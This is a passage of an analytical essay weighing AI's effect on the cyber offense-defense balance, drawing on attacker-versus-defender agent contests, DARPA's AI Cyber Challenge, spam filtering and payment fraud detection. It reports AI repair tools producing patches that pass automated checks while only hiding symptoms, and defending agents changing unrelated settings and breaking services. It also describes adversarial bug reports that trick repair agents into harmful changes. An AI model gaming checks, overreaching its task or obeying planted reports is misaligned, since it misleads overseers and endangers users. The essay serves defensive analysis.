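| Defender patches, keeps the service available and has no intruder | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6% to 28.2% |

The defenders' lead disappears under the first of these standards. Of the 25 machines that defenders patched, 14 lost some availability, compared with 7 of the 21 that they didn't patch. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Availability also decided ten of the eleven matches that had a winner, because the two teams' attack scores were equal in those ten.

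The last row of the table makes defense look worse than it was. Of the 39 defenses that fell short of the strictest standard, 26 were on machines that nobody broke into. The attackers' standard was also easier to meet, because getting in is only the first step of most attacks. Six of the 13 successful intruders read the ordinary user's file, and only one took full control of the machine. The 15-minute limit probably stopped some of the others from getting further.

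The match results give no sign that patching reduced break-ins, though the numbers are too small to show that it was useless. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines that defenders patched (32 percent) and 5 of the 21 that they didn't (24 percent). Some attackers may have got in before the patch or through a second flaw, and flaws that are easy for defenders to find are probably easy for attackers to find too, which could hide a benefit from patching.

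### Why a non-significant difference doesn't prove equality

Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and defense under either of the stricter standards, and they describe this as near-parity. Their data can't support that description, because a non-significant result means only that chance could easily have produced the observed gap if the true rates were equal, and chance could also have hidden a large true gap.

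The confidence intervals for the difference are wide. Under the first of the stricter standards, the interval runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. Under the second, it runs from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. The experiment therefore can't rule out a 20-point advantage for attackers, which would matter a great deal to a hospital.

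Much of the uncertainty comes from the small sample. Attackers got in 28.3 percent of the time, and defenders met the strictest standard 15.2 percent of the time. With the same percentages from four times as many matches, the gap would have been clearly significant. To show that two rates are about equal, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a difference that large. If ten points would matter, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to fall within ten points of zero.

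The choice of statistical test further weakens the claim of parity. Balassone and colleagues treated the attack and defense results as independent, which they argue makes differences harder to detect. If so, the finding that defenders patched more often than attackers got in is stronger, but a finding of no difference is weaker evidence of parity because the test is more likely to miss a real difference. The 46 deployments also came in pairs that shared a machine, so they may provide less information than 46 separate trials would.

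The experiment is evidence against the claim that AI attackers will always beat equally capable AI defenders, because in most matches the attackers didn't get in at all. Balassone and colleagues conclude that defenders should adopt AI security tools quickly, and they recommend the one they tested. Some of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the tool.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

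The AI Cyber Challenge gave automated defenders far more time and money, but did not set them against an opponent. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws in widely used programs. Seven teams' systems then worked on the programs for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models.

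Together, the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and they supplied patches for 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average. Some accounts give lower percentages because DARPA at first put the number of planted flaws at 70.

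According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the figure of $152 per task is the cost of each success of any kind, not only patches. Demonstrating that a flaw exists and correctly judging somebody else's bug report also count. The teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 43 planted and 11 real flaws, which comes to about $6,600 per patched flaw. A single system would probably have cost less, since the seven teams duplicated much of one another's work.

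*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by competitors and organizers, found that reliability decided the result. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the final. Another produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw and then crashed, and a fourth lost most of its patching score to a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Money did not hold most of the teams back. They spent less than 40 percent of the $945,000 available to them, and five of the seven used under a quarter of their budget for AI models.

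Team Atlanta's system kept running and won with nearly 80 percent more points than the runner-up. It also used the largest share of both budgets, so resources did help a team that could use them. A budget therefore helps defenders keep pace with attackers only to the extent that their systems run long enough to use it.

AI models helped find flaws that older tools missed. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing missed, including some that only a correctly structured spreadsheet or PDF file would trigger. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that pointed the systems to a recent change in the code. A software maker has the same information when it checks each change before release, but in open-source projects attackers can read the changes too.

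The finalists missed some flaws that fuzzing alone could find, usually for mundane reasons. For example, preparing the network analyzer Wireshark for testing produced 47 test programs of 455 megabytes each, which could fill a system's disk or memory. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that just applied the basic techniques reliably would have placed in the top three.

The gap between finding and patching matters more to the offense-defense balance. The systems patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, or about 80%. An attacker running the same software could have found the 11 that were left unpatched. In Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft Office files, several teams found seven flaws, but no team patched any of them. The overall totals combine the results of seven systems, so an organization that runs only one should expect to find and patch fewer flaws.

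### Patches that pass the tests

Automatic checks typically accept a patch if the program still builds, no longer crashes on the input that used to crash it, and passes its usual tests. To test how far these checks can be trusted, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair tools, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two reviewers then read the patches that had passed and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code, a general programming agent, and 26 of 57 from a tool designed for security patches.

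Many of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, if a flaw made a program loop forever, a tool might just cap the number of repetitions. Others blocked one way to reach a flaw but not another. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures.

A bad patch of this kind can be worse than none, because the defender treats the flaw as fixed. The two tools' fees for AI models totaled about $340, while the review took two person-weeks, so the scarce resource is people who can tell a good patch from a bad one.

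The finalists' patches varied widely in accuracy. Team Atlanta's patches were 84 percent accurate, and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, reached 79 percent. Two other teams reached 32 and 23 percent, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. One team reached 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict filtering, including five minutes of fuzzing after each patch, and partly to which challenges the team happened to patch.

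In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, automated systems attacked one another's software as well as defending their own. The AI Cyber Challenge dropped the attacks, so its patches were tested less rigorously than they would have been against an opponent. Zhang and colleagues suggest restoring the attacks by letting each system target its competitors' patches. DARPA's results so far show that AI can find and fix many flaws, but not how well the fixes hold up against an equally capable attacker.

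### The cost of attacking automated repair

Automated repair also creates a new target. Some tools write patches based on bug reports from the public, so an attacker can submit a false report that asks for a harmful change. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) say that such attacks cost a thousandth as much as defending against them, and that automated defenses detect only about 62 percent of them. They cite an experiment that Happe and Cito ran with Przymus, reported in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025).

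The thousand-to-one cost ratio depends on what counts as defense. In the experiment, each false report cost about $0.0003 to write. Checking it with the best filter cost $0.0027, about nine times as much. Running the repair tool on it cost $0.87, which accounts for the much larger gap.

The best single filter caught 47 percent of the false reports, and all the filters together caught 62 percent. An automated review of the finished patches raised security concerns about 30 of the 51, though a person still had to read the comments and decide what to do. The best filter and this review together caught 35 of the 51.

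Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 false reports to one project. Writing them costs $3, and the best filter can check them all for $27. If it catches 47 percent, running the repair tool on the rest costs about $4,600, compared with $8,700 without a filter. So the filter is well worth using, even though it costs more than the attack. In a test by Przymus and colleagues, it wrongly flagged only three of 100 genuine reports. A large company could easily pay the remaining bill, but a volunteer project might have to switch the repair tool off.

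These figures are better evidence about the cost of running a repair tool than about cyberdefense in general. They also leave out the largest possible loss, the damage done if one of the harmful patches reaches users.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Attackers' models have improved since the 15-minute contests. Happe and colleagues write that a new generation of models arrived around November 2025, and that reported success rates for one existing hacking agent were 16 to 25 times as high as before. The contest results are therefore a poor guide to how often a 2026 model would break in. They also don't show how well a newer defender would do, since better models may patch more cleanly too.

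In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In the 15-minute contests, by comparison, only one of 46 attackers gained full control of a single machine.

In describing the result, Happe and colleagues don't mention anyone defending the network. If nobody was, the simulation tested only the attacker. A model that can complete 32 steps in an undefended network may fail when somebody is watching. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, the attacker would get through all 32 undetected about 19 percent of the time. A convincing test would run the same simulation with and without a defender that uses an equally good model, and compare how far the attacker gets.

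Happe and colleagues expect AI to favor attackers in the short term but say it may eventually give more organizations access to good security testing. Their forecast rests largely on differences in cost and on the burden defenders already carry. Balassone and colleagues object that such arguments are conceptual and that their own contests found no significant advantage for attackers. The objection is fair, but the contests don't refute the forecast, because their results can't rule out a 20-point advantage for attackers and their design leaves out most of the practical difficulties on which the forecast depends.

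### What controlled settings leave out

The AI Cyber Challenge used open-source programs, and its organizers supplied the software needed to test them. An old hospital scanner may run a program that its manufacturer no longer supports and whose source code the hospital has never seen. Even a very good AI system for repairing source code can't do much there.

Health care is slow to apply patches. An official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the challenge, said the sector takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. As in Lohn and Jackson's model, writing patches in 45 minutes would help little if most of that delay comes after they are written.

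The defending agents in the 15-minute contests had the administrator's password and didn't need anyone's approval to make changes. In a bank, a change to a payment server may need approval from the team that runs it and a time slot when few customers are using it. Removing these steps would make the defender faster but would risk disrupting the service. In the contests, more than half of the machines that the agents patched lost some availability.

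**How the contest scored downtime.** The contest's rules fixed how much a break-in counted relative to an outage. Capturing both secret files was worth 300 points, and the most a team could lose by breaking its own services was 200. In one match, both defenders patched a flaw, and they finished with 0 and 50 of the 200 availability points. A shop might accept an hour offline to prevent the theft of its customers' card numbers, but an intensive care unit might not. A defender that scores well in the contest could therefore be useless or dangerous for an institution that weighs outages differently.

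Some of what the contests left out makes defenders look worse than they are. Both sides started at the same time, whereas a real institution can spend months closing flaws before anyone attacks. It can also keep backups, limit what an intruder can reach from any one machine, and spend days tracking the intruder down. The contests counted a defense as incomplete if the attacker got in, even if the intrusion did no damage.

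The contest's organizers assigned each attacking agent one machine, but a criminal who wants money can try many organizations and exploit any he gets into. If he has the contest's 28 percent chance against each of ten similar targets, and the attempts are independent, he has about a 96 percent chance of getting into at least one. He can also skip organizations that have a good defensive agent, or deceive an employee instead of attacking the software. None of these experiments gave attackers either option.

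## The record of spam filtering

For more than two decades, mail providers have used learned classifiers to filter spam from senders who can choose their targets and adapt, unlike the attackers in the laboratory contests. Spam is bulk email that its recipients didn't ask for. Most of it advertises something, but spammers use the same methods to send malicious software and phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to get passwords or money.

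### How a filter works

Filtering starts before any software reads the message. When a machine connects to deliver mail, the provider looks up that machine's reputation. Many providers refuse mail from machines on shared blocklists of recent spam senders.

The provider then uses three standards to check where the message comes from. SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature showing that the domain's owner takes responsibility for the message and that nobody has altered it on the way. DMARC ties these checks to the sender address the reader sees and lets the owner tell providers what to do with mail that fails. A fraudster can pass all three checks by registering a similar-looking domain, but that domain then acquires a reputation too.

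Next, a classifier estimates from the text how likely the message is to be spam. Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones.

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Honest messages containing it | Odds that a message with the word is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 190 | 10 | 19 to 1 |
| urgent | 80 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| timetable | 10 | 90 | 1 to 9 |

If spam and honest mail are equally common and the words occur independently, Bayes' rule lets the filter multiply the odds for each word. A message with "prize" and "urgent" has 76 to 1 odds of being spam, or a 98.7 percent chance. If it also contains "timetable", the odds fall to about 8.4 to 1, or 89 percent.

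Users label the training data when they report messages as spam or move legitimate ones out of the junk folder. The provider retrains the classifier on these examples and runs the new version on every account it hosts.

### Moves and countermoves

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described a filter of this kind that many others copied. He told an interviewer, Haskins, that he had invented only an effective, easy-to-implement variant of Bayesian spam filtering. Before trying a statistical filter, he spent about six months writing rules by hand. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam, with 1.2 percent false positives, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch without blocking more legitimate mail. His statistical filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, though he was filtering only his own mail.

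Graham thought that for most users, losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving spam. On that view, a filter should block a message only if the odds of spam are better than ten to one, a probability of about 91 percent, which is close to the 90 percent threshold he used.

Spammers had begun to misspell telltale words. This worked against fixed rules, but a retrained filter treated the misspelling as even stronger evidence of spam, because honest people hardly ever used it. Adding innocent words worked better. In the example above, one use of "timetable" brings the message just under Graham's threshold. Graham found that one spam message had got past his filter because it mentioned programming languages and a friend's surname. He took some comfort that those words would not have helped it past most other people's filters.

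In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described the contest between spammers and filters as a formal game. The spammer looks for the least damaging set of changes that will get a message past the filter. For example, adding "timetable" barely affects his sales pitch, while deleting "prize" weakens it. The filter's designer predicts these changes and adjusts the classifier to catch the altered messages. Dalvi and colleagues found that a filter that anticipated the changes did much better than one that didn't. Their model assumed that each side knew a great deal about the other, but real spammers and providers try to keep that information secret.

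The following year, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that adding 150 or fewer innocent words to blocked spam got half of it past two common types of filter. If the spammer could first send test messages to the filter, about 30 words were enough. Frequent retraining weakens the attack, because words that spammers overuse stop looking innocent.

Spammers also put their text in images, where word-counting filters could not read it. Filter makers added software that reads text in images, and spammers responded by speckling the backgrounds and distorting the letters. They found it harder to disguise the machines that sent the mail.

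According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), blocklists pushed spammers to send through botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose addresses don't yet have a bad record. Content filters pushed them to vary every message and send more messages. Kanich and colleagues thought these adaptations had changed how spammers worked without significantly changing the spam problem.

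In 2024 Google put more of the burden on honest senders. Its rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more emails a day to Gmail took effect on February 1, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)*. These senders have to authenticate their mail and let people leave a marketing list with one click, according to a summary by Leave Me Alone, which sells an unsubscribing tool. Google also recommends keeping spam complaints below 0.1 percent of messages and avoiding 0.3 percent, which is 15 complaints a day for someone who sends 5,000 emails. Like the signatures in Andreessen's example, authentication doesn't require a better model than the attacker's. But the bulk-sender rules don't apply to a fraudster who writes to ten companies a day.

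### What a spam message earns

Kanich and colleagues measured the spammers' side of the business by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. They ran some of the machines that passed orders from Storm's operators to the computers that sent the spam, and altered the orders so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. This let them count how many people clicked and how many tried to buy.

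Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy produced 28 attempted purchases, about one for every 12.5 million messages. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88. Sending the messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the going retail price of just under $80 per million.

Storm's operators were still sending this spam, so it was presumably profitable. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and therefore didn't pay the retail price for sending spam. The researchers saw only about 1.5 percent of the network, and from that they estimated that the whole campaign was taking in about $7,000 a day. They warned against generalizing from one campaign. The estimate is rough even for that campaign, because it is based on only 28 sales, and by chance alone a true average anywhere from about 19 to 40 could plausibly have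 produced that number.

A small fall in delivery can ruin a spammer whose margin is thin. Revenue came to about $7.80 per million messages, and the researchers estimated that the spammer would have kept half of that, or $3.90. If sending costs him $3.50, he makes 40 cents per million, and a 10 percent fall in the number of messages that reach inboxes leaves him with one cent. A filter can cause that fall by blocking 99.1 percent of spam instead of 99 percent, because the share that gets through drops from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Sending more doesn't help him once each additional million loses money.

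By the same arithmetic, spammers profit from even small gains in evasion. If a spammer rewrites his messages and the filter's catch rate falls from 99 percent to 98.9 percent, 10 percent more of them get through and his revenue rises by 10 percent.

The sales figures also leave out other harm. Storm sent about 120 million messages that tried to trick people into installing its software, and 541 computers ran the harmless program that the researchers had substituted for it. That is about one computer for every 220,000 messages, more than 50 times the rate of pharmacy sales. Without the substitution, each of those computers could have joined the botnet.

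### What filters catch now

Spam fell from 56 percent of global email traffic in 2017 (reported in Bisson, 2018) to 44.99 percent in 2025 (Kaspersky, 2026), according to the security company Kaspersky, which draws on data from its own products. That is a drop from about 127 spam messages for every 100 other messages to about 82. The percentage counts all the spam that is sent, including messages that people never see, and it also falls if legitimate email grows.

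Independent tests come closer to measuring the filters. Virus Bulletin (2026), which tests security products, found in March that Bitdefender's filter caught 99.979 percent of spam. Its *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016) reported that a Bitdefender filter caught 99.99 percent. The two tests used different mail, so the figures can't show whether the filter got slightly worse, but they suggest that the best filters kept up with ten years of changes in bulk spam.

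The published results may make the industry's filters look better than they are, because companies with poor filters have a reason to keep their results private. In the June 2026 round, half of the products took part privately, and their results were not published (Răileanu and Luca, 2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review*).

False positives still separate good filters from mediocre ones. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), the filter Coro caught 99.758 percent of spam and all the malware, but it narrowly missed an award because it blocked four legitimate messages, or about one in 260 (0.38 percent). At that rate, an office worker who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would lose about one a week.

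Google makes the largest claims, all about its own service. In *Email that keeps your private information safe*, it claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If these figures are right, up to about 14 million bad messages a day reach inboxes, or about one every six months for each of the 2.5 billion users Google claims. Many Gmail users will find this hard to believe. The true catch rate is probably lower, because a provider can't count spam that neither its software nor its users recognize.

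Wen (2024), a Google manager, writes in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a new language model blocks 20 percent more spam than before. Some years earlier, ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reported that Gmail was already blocking 99.9 percent of all spam. If so, at most 0.1 percent was left to catch, and the 20 percent must describe something narrower, perhaps a comparison with one older component of the filter. Wen also reports that users flagged 35 percent fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. This is closer to a measure of outcomes, but the number of flagged scams would also fall if scams had become more convincing and fewer people had noticed them.

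### Spam written by language models

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to estimate how much malicious email is AI-generated. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how they trained detectors to recognize text from language models and ran them on mail from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the messages sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers could use those messages to measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing.

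By April 2025, Barracuda's detectors attributed 51 percent of spam to AI, but only 14 percent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. *Large Language Model-Generated Textual Phishing Campaigns* (2025) cites a higher estimate from the security-training company KnowBe4, that 82 percent of phishing emails use language models. These figures cover different kinds of mail. Barracuda checked its detectors against mail from before ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether KnowBe4 did a similar check.

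The AI-written messages in the Barracuda study were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human ones, but they conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of one another, which suggests that spammers were testing which wording worked best. The low revenue per message may explain why spammers reuse a text instead of writing a new one for each recipient. Using a model to write each message, even at a thousandth of a cent apiece, would add $10 per million messages to a spammer's costs, which is more than Storm earned per million.

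It is less clear whether AI-written spam gets through filters more often. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, says in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers mainly use AI to evade filters and remove errors, and in Columbia Engineering's account that better writing makes spam harder to detect. Barracuda says only that better writing "likely" helps. The study couldn't test this because it used only mail that Barracuda had detected.

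Data on detected spam could hide AI's effect on evasion. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of human-written spam and 98 percent of AI-written spam, so that AI doubles a message's chance of getting through. If AI wrote 51 percent of the spam the filter caught, it wrote about 68 percent of the spam the filter missed. The caught spam would look the same if AI had no effect on evasion.

Teesside University researchers tested evasion with 63 phishing emails generated with GPT-4. Yahoo let 10 percent through, Gmail 86 percent and Outlook 96 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with Google's 99.9 percent unless text is only a small part of what the providers' filters use. A batch of 63 messages is too small to produce the surge of traffic and user reports that reveals a real campaign. The figures also don't show by themselves that using AI helped the emails get through. To test that, researchers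 would have to send comparable human-written messages in the same way and see how many got through.

Bulk spam may be a poor place to look for the effect of AI, because filters had long been able to handle both clumsy and polished messages. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), attackers used to choose between cheap, ineffective mail and expensive, effective mail. AI weakens that trade-off. In an experiment with 7,700 people, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that automatically personalized emails almost tripled the click rate at minimal cost.

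### Losses from business email compromise

Losses from targeted fraud remain high despite the providers' success against spam. Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) reports close to $2.8 billion in losses to business email compromise in 2024, from 21,442 complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The 2025 total was almost $3.05 billion, according to CyberScoop, and victims sent most of the money by wire transfer. IC3 ranks business email compromise second among crime types by loss, behind investment fraud.

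Complaints rose to 24,768 in 2025, according to TrendFlows, which cites a law firm's analysis. That is about 16 percent more than in 2024. Losses rose by about 9 percent, so the average loss per complaint fell from roughly $130,000 to $123,000. Some of the increase may come from more victims reporting. Still, these figures show no sign that better filters have reduced the harm.

They don't show that AI caused the increase either. TrendFlows cites a second law firm, Alston & Bird, which put losses from cases with a confirmed link to AI at more than $30 million, about 1 percent of the 2025 total. Across all types of fraud, victims attributed nearly $893 million in losses to AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The 1 percent is probably too low, because a victim who receives a well-written email usually can't tell whether AI wrote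 it. The Barracuda detectors' figure of 14 percent may be closer to AI's true share of the emails, but it doesn't measure AI's share of the losses. The crime was also costing billions before language models could have contributed much.

A single success brings in so much money that filtering can hardly make the attack unprofitable. The average loss is $123,000. Storm's operators would have had to send nearly 16 billion pharmacy spam messages to earn that much.

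Suppose instead that a fraudster makes $100,000 from one in every thousand targeted emails that reach an inbox, so each delivered email is worth $100 on average. If researching and writing one costs him $10, a filter has to block more than 90 percent of his emails before he loses money. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, the filter has to block more than 99.9 percent.

### Why the success doesn't carry over

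Much of the success against bulk spam comes from the way email is organized. A few large providers protect billions of accounts, so a report from one user can protect all the others. The reports also arrive fast. Some Storm machines weren't on a major blocklist when they received their orders but appeared there later. Half of those were listed within about an hour and a half. Users don't have to install anything, because the provider updates the filter on its own servers. In Lohn and Jackson's model of software patches, by contrast, half of machines are still unpatched after 100 days.

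In terms of the parity argument, nearly all of the defenders' resources are now used in the right place. That wasn't true everywhere in 2008, when Kanich and colleagues found many small domains that appeared to have no effective defense against spam.

The fourth advantage is that when a filter misses a message, the reader usually loses only the second it takes to delete it. A provider can therefore leave doubtful messages in the inbox, learn from the complaints and catch the next batch.

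A large provider can still improve its filter against targeted fraud for every customer overnight, but it has much less to learn from than it does with bulk spam. A single email about a real invoice doesn't stand out in its traffic the way a million copies of one advertisement do. If the fraudster has broken into a supplier's mailbox, the message also passes every authentication check and comes from an address with a long history of legitimate email. Răileanu and Luca similarly observe that email threats are increasingly disguised as ordinary business workflows.

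Labels arrive late or not at all. An employee who pays a false invoice may not find out until the real supplier asks for the money weeks later. By then the fraudster will be using a different name, story and bank account. Filters can also obstruct reporting. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) from APWG, an industry group that collects phishing reports, notes that mail systems sometimes flag phishing emails as harmful and stop users from forwarding them to the group. APWG recorded 425,808 phishing attacks in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023.

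Missing a fraudulent message also costs more than missing ordinary spam, so the filter should be stricter. Suppose one missed fraud in a hundred leads to the average loss, so that each miss costs about $1,230 on average, and that blocking an honest invoice costs $100. A company should then block any message with more than about a 7.5 percent chance of being fraudulent, whereas Graham's threshold for ordinary spam was 90 percent.

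Even with a good detector, fewer than 7.5 percent of flagged messages may be fraudulent, because fraudulent invoices are so rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails about payments in a year, two of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 95 percent of frauds while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest messages. It will flag about 100 honest emails and, on average, 1.9 frauds. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged messages are fraudulent, so blocking them all would cost about $10,000 and prevent about $2,300 in expected losses.

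The company could instead have someone check the flagged messages, which is worthwhile on these figures if each check costs less than about $23. Calling the supplier on a number already on file may well cost less than that, and the supplier's answer doesn't depend on how well the fraudster wrote the email.

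## The record of fraud detection

A card issuer has to judge each purchase while the customer waits at the checkout, whereas a company can phone a supplier about a doubtful invoice. FICO, which sells fraud-scoring software, says in its post *We Need Defensive AI to Protect Us From AI Attacks* that businesses have used AI against fraud and financial crime for more than 25 years. Banks also count the money they and their customers lose, so payment fraud offers a better measure of harm than spam does.

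### How a bank scores a payment

When a customer pays, the bank's software turns the payment into a list of features, including the amount, the kind of shop, the country, the time since the last payment, and whether the customer has used this phone or computer before. A model trained on past payments combines the features into a score.

The bank then sets thresholds. If scores run from 0 to 999, it might allow payments below 800, block those above 950, and require a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone for those in between. A grocery purchase near home might score 20 and go through. An order for £900 of electronics from a foreign website, placed at 3 a.m. on an unfamiliar computer, might score 870, and the customer would have to enter the code.

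The bank learns from disputes whether it judged a payment correctly, and disputes can take a long time to arrive. A cardholder may not notice a false charge until the monthly statement, and the victim of an investment scam may not realize for years. Until then, the training data list the fraud as an honest payment. The bank also often can't be sure whether a payment it blocked would have been fraudulent. So a new kind of fraud can run for weeks before the model has examples of it.

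### How criminals test the model

Before banks used models, they relied on fixed rules, which criminals could work out by trial. FICO gives the example of a rule that stops purchases of more than $250 made between 3 and 6 p.m. at a grocery store new to the customer. A criminal who knows only that the limit is below $512 can find it to within a dollar in nine attempted purchases by halving the range each time. A neural network is harder to work out this way because its response to the amount depends on many other features.

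FICO describes how criminals could learn which payments a bank's fraud model would let through. They would pose as a new merchant or break into a real one's systems, send millions of test transactions, and record the score for each. They could then train their own model to give the same scores and use it to search for payments that the bank would approve. FICO's answer is a model that returns misleading scores when it detects such testing. For example, it might give low fraud scores to test purchases of electronics between $300 and $500, so that the bank can catch criminals who later attempt fraudulent purchases of that kind.

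The post gives no documented case of criminals copying a bank's model this way, and FICO has applied for a patent on the remedy. A criminal would usually see only whether a payment went through, which reveals much less than a score. But criminals commonly run simpler tests, such as making small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, says in its *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* that industrial-scale support services let this card testing flourish in 2025.

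### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

Suppose 100 of a million payments are fraudulent. A detector that catches 95 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest payments will stop 95 frauds and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent of the payments it flags are fraudulent.

These proportions are realistic. In the first half of 2023, fraud made up 0.015 percent of transactions on cards issued in the European Economic Area, or 150 per million, according to The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments*. The figure was 0.003 percent, or 30 per million, for credit transfers, which send money straight from one account to another. The same detector, applied to credit transfers, would raise about 350 false alarms for every fraud it stopped.

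The table shows what various improvements would do for the million payments with 100 frauds.

| Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Frauds stopped | False alarms | Share of flags that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The average card fraud in Britain cost £158 in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, compiled from its members' data. At that average, stopping 95 of 100 frauds saves about £15,000, and stopping the other five would save only £790 more. If refusing an honest payment costs £5 in lost business and annoyance, blocking every flagged payment costs about £50,000, far more than it saves. With a tenth as many false alarms, blocking would cost £5,000, less than it saves.

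Once a detector is this good, a better model helps mostly by bothering fewer honest customers. A bank can also lower the cost of each false alarm by asking the customer for a passcode. If that causes 20 pence worth of trouble, challenging all the flagged payments costs about £2,000, and even the original detector is worth running.

British banks stopped 70 pence of every £1 of attempted unauthorized fraud in 2025. They could presumably have stopped more by lowering their thresholds for flagging payments, but with more false alarms.

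A criminal with a thousand stolen card numbers can try them all. A failed attempt does him little harm, and he has no honest customers to lose. But a suspicious payment may lead the bank to cancel the card, and he has to turn what he steals into cash. He often does this through money mules, who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. UK Finance reports that its members and the police disrupted the activity of 12,438 mules in 2025.

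The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) that scammers have a version of the false-positive problem too, because they waste time on people who reply but never pay. An absurd story can help them by putting off everyone except the most gullible. An AI system that holds the conversations saves scammers much of that time, so they can use a believable story and pursue many more people who are unlikely to pay, while a bank's false alarms still affect paying customers.

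### Card fraud per unit of spending

The table gives fraud losses in cents or pence for every 100 dollars or pounds that people spent or withdrew. The longest series comes from the Nilson Report, a trade publication on card payments that surveys issuers, merchants' banks and card networks. Its figures appear in its own releases, *Card Fraud Losses Reach $21.84 Billion in 2015* (2016), *Card Fraud Losses Dip to $28.58 Billion* (2021) and *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), and in PYMNTS's *U.S. Leads the World in Credit Card Fraud, states The Nilson Report* and The Paypers' *USD 27.85 bln losses reached in payment card fraud* (2019). The Australian industry body AusPayNet publishes a similar rate in *Fraud Statistics Jan 20* (2021) and, most recently, *Fraud Statistics Jan* (2025).

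| Year | World | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4.46 | | |
| 2015 | 6.97 | | |
| 2018 | 6.86 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 2019 | 6.78 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.81 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 2023 | 6.58 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 2024 | 6.43 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | | 5.7 | |

David Robertson, the Nilson Report's publisher, says that AI tools have helped the industry build its best fraud models ever and that criminals "are no longer outpacing the good guys who fight them." The worldwide fraud rate supports a weaker claim. It fell by 8 percent between 2015 and 2024, but in 2024 it was still 44 percent higher than in 2010, when banks already used neural networks. Online shopping, where a thief needs only the card's details, probably caused some of the rise before 2015.

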